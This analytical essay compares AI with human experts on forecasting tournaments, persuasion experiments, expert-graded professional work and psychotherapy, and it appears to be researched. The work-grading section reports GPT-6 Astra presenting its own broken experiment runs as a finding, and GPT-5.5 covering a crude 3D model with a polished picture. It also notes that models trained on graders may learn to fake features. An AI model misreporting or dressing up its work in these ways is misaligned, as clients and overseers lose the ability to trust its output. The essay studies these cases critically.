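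Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, which satisfies Meehl's rule against choosing a method by its success on the test cases. For a yes-or-no question, it took the median forecast of the ten bots and the median forecast of the ten Pros. The bots' head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave to it. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

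Suppose the Pros forecast an 80% chance of an event and the bots forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, the bots score +41, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the Pros gave it 20%. If the Pros' 80% is right, the bots will lose on four out of five such questions but average only −2.6.

Metaculus and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages for the bot team:

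| Season | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 57% instead of 70%. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the Pros were winning easily, with no sign that the bots were catching up, but a year later the two teams were about level.

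The *p*-value for the summer result is 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because the *p*-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could still be better.

In spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This also happens in the example above, so the larger margins may only mean that the bots made less confident forecasts. Metaculus also found that the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical questions, although there were only 21 numerical questions.

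The best individual people are still ahead of the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer four did, and Wilson reports that Pros took six of the top ten places. The ranking of individuals is less reliable than the comparison between teams, because with so many entrants some will rank high by luck. Adding weaker bots to the bot team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

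The Pro "team" forecast is also a median of ten people's forecasts rather than a joint forecast. If discussion helps Pros as much as it helped Tetlock's volunteers, a real team might still be clearly better than the bots. Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction most firmly for teams.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions each season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, with a Preseen system third. In July, Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won the contest before.

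The winners were specialised systems that put a language model through a long research process. Metaculus's own bots, which add little more than a news search to a standard model, had come 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three earlier Cups, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

With over a thousand entrants and only fifty questions, the winner is probably lucky as well as good. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, but they helped change his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He used to think that hard-to-explain judgment mattered a great deal in forecasting. He now suspects that people often rely on it because the full analysis would take them a week, and an AI can do that analysis in half an hour.

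### ForecastBench and the market price

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, compares AI with the superforecasters themselves on the institute's continuing test of forecasters. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on those by May. The other half come from prediction markets and similar websites and often require judgment about one-off events. On these, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the institute says no model had done before.

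Across all the questions, Cassi's system did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). The main caveat is that the AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems' questions are mostly later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

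*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has an obvious financial interest, but the research on teams supports its point.

Another objection is that an AI could do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market's price, which every entrant is given. The price works as a probability. A contract that costs 36 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 36%. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate, after allowing for the few that would look better by luck in so many tests.

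An entrant that is given the price but forecasts something different is much like a hiring manager who overrules a job test. Most of these entrants would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

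This is partly unfair to the entrants, because ForecastBench measures them against the market price on the day their forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price they see. But Dominus calculates that even against the older price, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

The objection also applies to the superforecasters, because they saw the market prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". They also fail the strict test. Dominus argues that it is reasonable to test Cassi's system and the superforecasters without its allowance for luck, because other people had singled them out beforehand. On that basis both beat the market, Cassi's system by 0.022 in Brier score (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (*p* = 0.017). So the best AI and the best people seem to improve on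 an already good market price by about the same small amount.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market on American interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Some AI companies report much better results. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, and if the story is true, the system did more than copy market prices. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories are a poor guide to how often AI beats a market.

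### Debaters against chatbots

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with some of the best human persuaders in the world. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for the policy. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Afterwards they rated their agreement again.

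The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped to choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. These are the average changes in agreement, compared with a chat about something non-political:

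| Persuader | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve by a statistically clear amount. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and none scored higher than the AI. Few comparisons in the clinical versus statistical debate have tested the best experts so directly.

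The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely related to how many minds changed, whether or not the claims were accurate.

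Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most areas. It seems to matter a great deal in written argument. They could reply that people with simple tools would narrow the gap. The experiment stopped everyone from pasting text, whereas a canvasser at work might have a file of prepared answers. Such a file might be enough for a tie, but nobody has tested this.

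Irreducible error also fits persuasion less well than forecasting. A forecaster can do no better than the true probability, but how well a persuader can do depends on how far people will change their minds. The human debaters were some way short of that limit, because the AI changed the views of similar people more on the same topics.

### Giving away a pound

These conversations changed opinions about public policy, which people can do without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something closer to this, using real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the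 AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar evidence from an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. Giving away 21 pence goes slightly against a person's financial interest, but someone who is glad to have helped a child has not acted against what they want overall. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour consequential but low-stakes. When they offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

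The donations therefore don't refute the prediction. A proper test would require persuading people to give up something they would badly miss, such as their savings or the password to their bank account, and ethics committees are unlikely to allow that. The best evidence may have to come from fraud investigators, who could compare how often AI and human scams succeed, although the two would probably target different people.

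Still, the AI's advantage probably wouldn't disappear just because the stakes were higher. It outperformed the canvassers at their own job, for a cause their firm had spent years promoting. The result should reduce confidence in the prediction about persuasion, even though the prediction doesn't strictly cover it.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An AI that wins arguments in an experiment may have little influence elsewhere, because people have to be willing to have the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot much like ChatGPT for their ordinary purposes. After a month, the researchers secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against the users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to bring the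 subject up only where it fitted naturally. Other people used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

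The main difficulty was bringing up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-argument group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the other 60% was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar instruction about social media and paid people to discuss that topic. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

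Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, which makes the conversation look more effective than a later measurement would. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The eight-week experiment suggests that being more persuasive in a conversation gives an AI much less power over public opinion than the 21-point result implies. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI is better than people at persuasion.

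### What would settle it

The forecasting prediction has survived so far, but it has not had a hard test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to roughly match trained people and stay at that level, while their opponents expect it to surpass them. Both sides should have expected parity in 2026, because AI has to match people before it can surpass them. A lasting lead over the best human teams would refute the prediction, but a win in a single Cup or a comparison with superforecasters' answers from 2024 would not.

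A small lead would take a while to confirm. The margin of error in Metaculus's spring contest was 3.6 points on 99 questions. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 320 questions, or more than three seasons, if the results were equally variable. A ten-point lead would probably be clear after one season. The two sides could also disagree about whether a two-point lead was "meaningful", which is a good reason to agree on a number beforehand.

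In his July essay, Alexander called the prediction "a great test case". He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he had thought about this argument for longer than any of their others without finding a decisive answer. AI is far better than people at chess, Go and protein folding, which are narrow problems. Forecasting is messier and draws on many human abilities at once. Alexander argues that if AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

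By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He asked how much of this success would carry over to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if the Democrats won an election. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score that forecast, just as nobody can score a prediction of what a defendant would do if released when the judge has jailed him.

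Two years of results could show whether AI forecasters keep improving or level off, but a levelling-off would be weaker evidence about other skills than Alexander suggests. The key question, according to an Economist article that also appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), is whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. If it does, AI forecasters will level off once they have removed nearly all the avoidable error, and this would reveal nothing special about people. It also wouldn't imply a limit on persuasion, since AI is already much better than trained people at changing opinions but only level with them at forecasting. Continued improvement would be easier to interpret, because it would mean that even the best human forecasters had been making avoidable errors.

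## Professional work that only other experts can grade

An election result shows how accurate a forecast was, but most reports, designs, memos and business plans have no outcome that reliably shows how good they are. A client can win a case despite a poor legal memo, for example. People therefore tend to ask another professional to judge such work, and tests of AI use that judgment as the criterion. By this measure, AI was beating experienced professionals at well-specified tasks by early 2026 but still failing most complete projects.

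### How GDPval works

OpenAI built the broadest test of this kind, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of the American economy. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each.

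*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to send a customer a quote, and another in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

Another expert from the same occupation grades the results by reading the request and ranking unlabelled work by a person and by AI. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the main results, each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people graded every attempt. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

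In 2025, graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the expert's work 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Much stronger models have come out since, so that figure is probably out of date.

The model and the expert work from the same request and files, which meets Meehl's condition about equal facts. But someone has already defined the task and collected everything needed to do it. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. They also left out work that depends on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge, so an expert had little chance to use a broken-leg exception.

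*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI affects some fields much more than others. Its test concentrates on areas such as chip design and finance. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but a broad sample better shows how AI compares with professionals in general.

### An employer's standard and a client's

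Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

In an earlier round in October, the models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the written criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as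 an important finding about the models.

Work that meets 65% of the criteria may be less than 65% finished, because the criteria it met may be the easier ones. An AI can score much higher and still produce a lot of unusable work. If a report has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

However, Epoch measured the models' work against a standard, and an employee's first draft may not meet every criterion either. GDPval compares AI output with work produced by people. A model could beat most professionals' work on GDPval and still fail Epoch's test if the professionals' work would also have needed revision.

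Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 more favourably. He called it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also noted that most jobs include a good deal of other work.

Brand and Burnham describe the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, building plans, videos and music. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

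When the index appeared, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, less than a year later.

The gap between 74% and 15.8% partly reflects the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects depend on images, sound and design software, which AI handles less well. Length seems to matter less than expected, since AI was no less likely to succeed at Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer.

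### When graders disagree

The human graders on GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. Suppose that one of the two products is always really better and that each grader independently picks it with probability *g*. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong, and if *g* is 0.824, the chance of that is

0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71.

If the AI's product is really better in a share *w* of the tasks, its expected win rate is

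0.824*w* + 0.176(1 − *w*) = 0.176 + 0.648*w*.

| Tasks where the AI's work is really better | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 100% | 82% |

Random disagreement among graders pulls every score towards 50%, and if they all chose at random, even a very poor model would score 50%. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that AI and experts are equally good or that the graders can't tell good work from bad.

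This sort of error would make GPT-5.2 Pro's lead look too small. Excluding ties, it won about 70% of comparisons, which would correspond to a true win rate of about 80% if the graders were as reliable as in 2025. A majority vote of three graders would reduce this error, because the majority would be right about 92% of the time. More comparisons with one grader each would make the average steadier but would not correct its bias toward 50%.

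But the calculation treats all disagreement as error. Two partners in a law firm may want different things from a memo. If so, the 71% partly measures how much tastes differ, and some tasks have no correct winner.

With 220 tasks, luck in choosing them could also move a score by up to about seven points either way, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was consistent with parity. Each occupation has only five of these tasks, and a model that clearly won four of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99% in that occupation.

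### Polish and substance

Errors that all the graders share are more worrying, because they don't show up as disagreement. Suppose the AI writes 100 memos, of which 40 have better substance than the expert's and 80 look better. If graders go by substance 70% of the time and by looks 30% of the time, the AI's win rate will be

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%.

The AI appears to be slightly ahead, although its substance is worse in most of the memos.

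GDPval shows signs that appearance influences graders. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to view its pages as images and check them, its win rate rose by five points. These results don't prove that graders overvalue looks, because the same instructions told GPT-5 to check for mistakes, and a client has good reason to dislike a slide that nobody can read. But Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what encourages the graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearances.

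The Remote Labor Index has a clearer example. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which is noticeable only when the design file is opened.

Graders in a hurry are most likely to miss such things, and an automated grader may not be able to open the file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader and tuned it to match people's overall verdict on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted 6.3%. Language models also changed more minds than elite debaters did, largely by making more claims, so a long, confident memo might persuade a tired grader more than it should.

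A stricter scoring rule can help. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a test of 120 legal tasks in which work with a material hallucination (an invented fact or source that matters) gets no credit, even if it meets every written criterion. Under this rule, polish counts for much less, provided the judges find the invention.

### Does AI need answers it can check?

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He had in mind training in which a model tries a problem many times and high-scoring attempts are made more likely. This works best if people agree on what a good answer is and can check many answers quickly and accurately, giving partial credit. A sudoku, for example, takes much less time to check than to solve. Wei expected AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

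Expert grading does badly on nearly all of these conditions. If each comparison took an hour, a training run with a million attempts would need a million hours of experts' time, or about 500 people working full time for a year. The experts would also often disagree.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They have begun testing AI agents on long, messy tasks, including research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Hong and colleagues at Epoch similarly found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

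One answer to Wei's problem is to break the expert's verdict into a written checklist. It is hard to give medical answers consistent overall marks, but another language model can check in seconds whether an answer tells the patient to go to hospital. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model on medical and science questions, with a second model marking each answer against a checklist for that question. The trained model did better on a test of health advice than one trained on single overall marks. That test also used checklists, although doctors had written them, so the result shows that AI can learn to meet such criteria but is weaker evidence that the criteria capture good advice.

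A checklist is also a proxy, with the same risks as the hospital software that predicted costs. A model trained on scores from a grader that never opens the design file may learn to fake features such as bathrooms more often. The Center for AI Safety's automated grader ranked the models in nearly the right order, though it greatly overrated the newest ones. Training depends mostly on knowing which attempts are better, so a grader can be useful for training even if its absolute scores are unreliable. But ranking different models is easier than telling which of two attempts by the same model is better.

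Progress on expert-graded work has also been fast. The best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74% within months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold. AI may have improved even faster at checkable tasks, so the gap between the two kinds of work could still be widening. Part of that widening may come from unreliable grading. With graders as unreliable as those in the example above, a real improvement of ten points shows up as only six and a half.

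Ease of checking also does not fully explain which projects AI can do. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music among the jobs AI still cannot do, although anyone with a good ear can compare a transcription with the recording. It lists digital art among the jobs current models finish in minutes, although art is largely a matter of taste. Wei's argument is about what training can achieve, and perhaps nobody has yet put much effort into training AI to transcribe music. But predicting which professions AI will do well in requires knowing what it can see, hear and operate, as well as how easily someone can check its work.

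### Disability assessments in Poland

Experts can also agree with an AI because both make the same questionable assumption. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists judged whether someone needs constant or long-term care because they can't live independently. Polish disability boards have to answer this question, sometimes after an assessment of less than ten minutes, and a yes can bring support that a family depends on.

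The cases were fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. The researchers tried to trigger two familiar biases by moving the bad news to the beginning in some versions and attaching a photograph of the person looking unhappy in others. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. Either both were resistant to these biases or, as the researchers acknowledge, the changes were too subtle.

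The models resembled the physicians in a more important way. These are the average numbers of yes answers for ten cases:

| Who decided | Yes answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4 |
| Physicians | 3.7 |
| Language models | 3.6 |

The physicians and psychologists had similar opinions of how well the people in the cases functioned, but they interpreted the legal phrase "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians took it to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs and communication. The models' definitions were mostly like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition, but this did not make it answer yes more often.

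The models would do well if physicians graded these decisions, but would look too strict to psychologists. No later event shows which group is right, because they disagree about what the law should count as a need. Wodziński and colleagues favour the broader reading of need, and the World Health Organization's standard for assessing disability also includes taking part in social life.

They also call both groups inconsistent, because ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly related to decisions about care. The evidence for this is limited. The analysis seems to compare each rater's totals, and a rater who scores harshly on the five-point scale could still make sensible decisions from case to case. With only 35 experts, the study could also have missed a real relationship.

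The models did express more humility than the experts, averaging 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, compared with the experts' 29. But in neither group were humbler answers associated with more consistent decisions, so a grader who takes a modest tone as a sign of good judgment would be rewarding presentation.

### Who writes the criteria?

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that experts have to supply the standards for judging AI on subjects such as health, defence and politics. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

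Their method begins with long interviews in which senior experts look at an AI's answers and explain what is good or bad about them. The researchers turn these explanations into written standards, which other experts apply to a set of examples. An AI judge then learns to reproduce the experts' labels. In a trial on news reporting, two experts judging whether answers were neutral agreed with a score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges adjusted in this way matched the experts' views of source quality much better than leading models did without it.

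Goldfarb and colleagues take Meehl's work as support because it suggests that expertise is most reliable when turned into an explicit procedure. This is a fair reading, and Einhorn's biopsy study supports it. But Einhorn could check his formula against how long the patients lived, whereas an AI judge that matches the experts' labels will reproduce any mistake they share.

Goldfarb and colleagues also suggest that intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may give experts enough feedback to develop sound intuition, and they cite Kahneman and Klein on the conditions this requires. But Kahneman and Klein used Shanteau's list of poor experts, which included both court judges and intelligence analysts. The case for having experts write the criteria is stronger in fields where someone has checked that the experts know what matters.

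Clearer standards would probably make experts agree more, but that wouldn't show that the standards were right. If the Polish boards had a rule that "basic life needs" meant eating, washing and dressing, physicians and psychologists would give more similar answers. A rule that also included communication would have the same effect, and more people would get care. Goldfarb and colleagues refer deep disagreements to a larger group of experts and, if that fails, take a majority vote. If everyone in the Polish study voted with their profession, the physicians' definition would win by 18 votes to 17.

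## A forecast for psychotherapy, worked from the cases

To forecast how AI will do in a new profession, we have to decide which earlier cases that profession resembles. The table below compares the main ones. "Exceptions" are instances where experts departed from a formula or a computer's forecast.

| Case | Fixed answers? | Inputs recorded? | Criterion | Feedback to experts | What exceptions added | Who is ahead now |
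|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Yes | Mostly | Fair | Little, and late | Not measured | Formula |
| Psychosis or neurosis | Yes | Yes | Hospital staff's opinion | Little | Almost nothing | Formula |
| Graduate admissions | Yes | Mostly | Missing for rejected applicants | Slow and partial | Nothing found | Formula |
| Hiring | Yes | Partly | Good, but narrow | Slow and partial | Usually a loss | Formula |
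| Sales planning | Yes | Partly | Good | Fast | A gain from large changes | People adjusting software |
| Stomach bleeding | Yes | Partly | Fair | Partial | A small gain | Depends on the cutoff |
| Bail | Yes | Mostly | Missing for jailed defendants | None on those jailed | A loss for most judges | Formula |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Good | By the next day | A gain, until automatic corrections improved | Machines, for routine forecasts |
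| Difficult diagnoses | No | Only on request | Good | Mixed | Not measured | AI, over generalists |
| World events | Yes | No | Good | Prompt, in tournaments | A small gain over market prices | Level |
| Persuasion | No | No | Good for immediate effects | Quick | Not measured | AI |
| Work graded by experts | No | No | Other experts' opinions | Other people's opinions | Not measured | AI on defined tasks, people on whole projects |

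### Which features matter

AI beats experts at difficult diagnosis and persuasion, where the possible answers are endless, but only matches them at forecasting world events, where most questions have a short list of answers. So whether the answers are fixed doesn't explain who wins. Formulas could not compete with experts without recorded inputs, but these inputs matter less now that language models can read ordinary text.

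Fast feedback seems to help experts but not to keep them ahead. Sales planners and weather forecasters did much better against their software than bail judges did against a points table, but the weather forecasters eventually lost their lead. Experts can also learn little from feedback. Grove and Meehl report that Goldberg told judges the right answer immediately after each of 861 personality profiles, and that the judges still did much worse than a simple formula. Grove and Meehl add that a statistician can use the same feedback to improve the formula.

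Experts have done best when they had specific information that the machine lacked, such as that a big customer was leaving. Their vague impressions of a job applicant or a defendant usually made decisions worse. Task size also matters, since AI often beats professionals at a well-defined piece of work but fails at a complete project.

Twelve cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they come from work that somebody had found a way to measure, as do the 136 studies. The table can help in deciding whether to raise or lower a starting estimate, but not exactly by how much.

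### Three parts of a therapist's job

Psychotherapy, Meehl's own profession, involves several very different tasks. A therapist has to notice which clients are likely to get worse or drop out, choose a treatment and conduct the sessions. The first task is much like predicting parole violations. Choosing a treatment is more like deciding bail, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different choice. Conducting the sessions is closest to persuasion, although the results take months to appear.

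Formulas at least matched experts in 94% of the pooled studies and clearly beat them in 46%. Each forecast below is the probability that a claim holds up, assuming someone publishes a large, fair comparison by the date given. The forecasts illustrate how to reason from the record, starting from whichever of those two figures fits the claim and adjusting it by judgment.

| Task | Claim | Starting figure | Forecast | By the end of |
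|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting who will get worse | Machine clearly ahead of therapists | 46% | 90% | 2028 |
| Spotting who will drop out | Machine clearly ahead of therapists | 46% | 75% | 2028 |
| Choosing a treatment | Machine's choices clearly better than therapists' | 46% | 20% | 2030 |
| Therapy for mild or moderate anxiety and depression | AI's clients do at least as well as human therapists' clients | 94% | 65% | 2030 |
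| Therapy for severe illness | AI's clients do at least as well as human therapists' clients | 94% | 20% | 2030 |

"Clearly ahead" means a lead of about ten percentage points, roughly the margin Grove and colleagues required. For warnings, this would mean catching ten more of every 100 clients who get worse, with the same number of false alarms.

### Spotting who will get worse or leave

Many clinics already ask clients to fill in a short questionnaire at each session. More advanced systems compare the client's scores with how earlier clients usually progressed and warn the therapist if the client is doing much worse than expected.

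Without help, therapists are bad at noticing when clients are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists named 3 of their 550 clients as likely to get worse, but 40 did by the end of treatment. The original paper, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), reports that by the third session, a questionnaire and a set of rules had flagged 85% of the clients who got worse, and by the end they had flagged all of them.

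The second of those figures is less impressive than it sounds, because by the end of treatment a questionnaire mostly records a decline that has already happened. The first is more useful, but comparing it with the therapists' 3 is unfair to them, because they raised hardly any alarms. If the rules also flagged a fifth of the 510 clients who did not get worse, they would have given 34 correct warnings and 102 false ones. Therapists who had to name 136 clients would have caught about 10 of the 40 clients who got worse by choosing at random, and presumably more by using what they knew.

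Even so, the evidence that therapists are too optimistic comes from more than one study. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, clinicians without feedback overestimated their clients' chances at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Raising the estimate from 46% to 90% is a big adjustment, since it multiplies the odds by about ten, but this task has nearly everything that favours a formula, including two possible outcomes, coded inputs and thousands of earlier clients. The 90% should fall to about 50% if therapists who saw the same scores and raised the same number of alarms caught nearly as many clients as the rules did.

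The forecast for dropout is less certain. *Attitudes of Austrian Psychotherapists Towards Process and Outcome Monitoring* cites more recent estimates that about 20% of clients leave early. A client may tell her therapist that she is moving to another city or can't afford the fees, and a questionnaire about symptoms would not record this. The 75% should come down if therapists know about most of these departures in advance.

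Warnings help clients only slightly on average. The largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues cover pooled 58 studies and found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, which means a client whose therapist gets feedback has about a 54% chance of doing better than a client whose therapist does not. Feedback also reduced dropout, by enough to lower a 20% rate to about 17%. The effect on clients who were doing badly was larger, between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations, when therapists also got tools for working out what was wrong.

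Even these modest gains may be overestimated, since most of the studies measured success with the same questionnaire that provided the feedback. A client who knows the therapist is watching the score may start to answer differently.

### Choosing a treatment

A client who has had cognitive behavioural therapy never finds out how another treatment would have worked. Randomised trials can compare the average results of two treatments, but they can't show which would have been better for a particular person.

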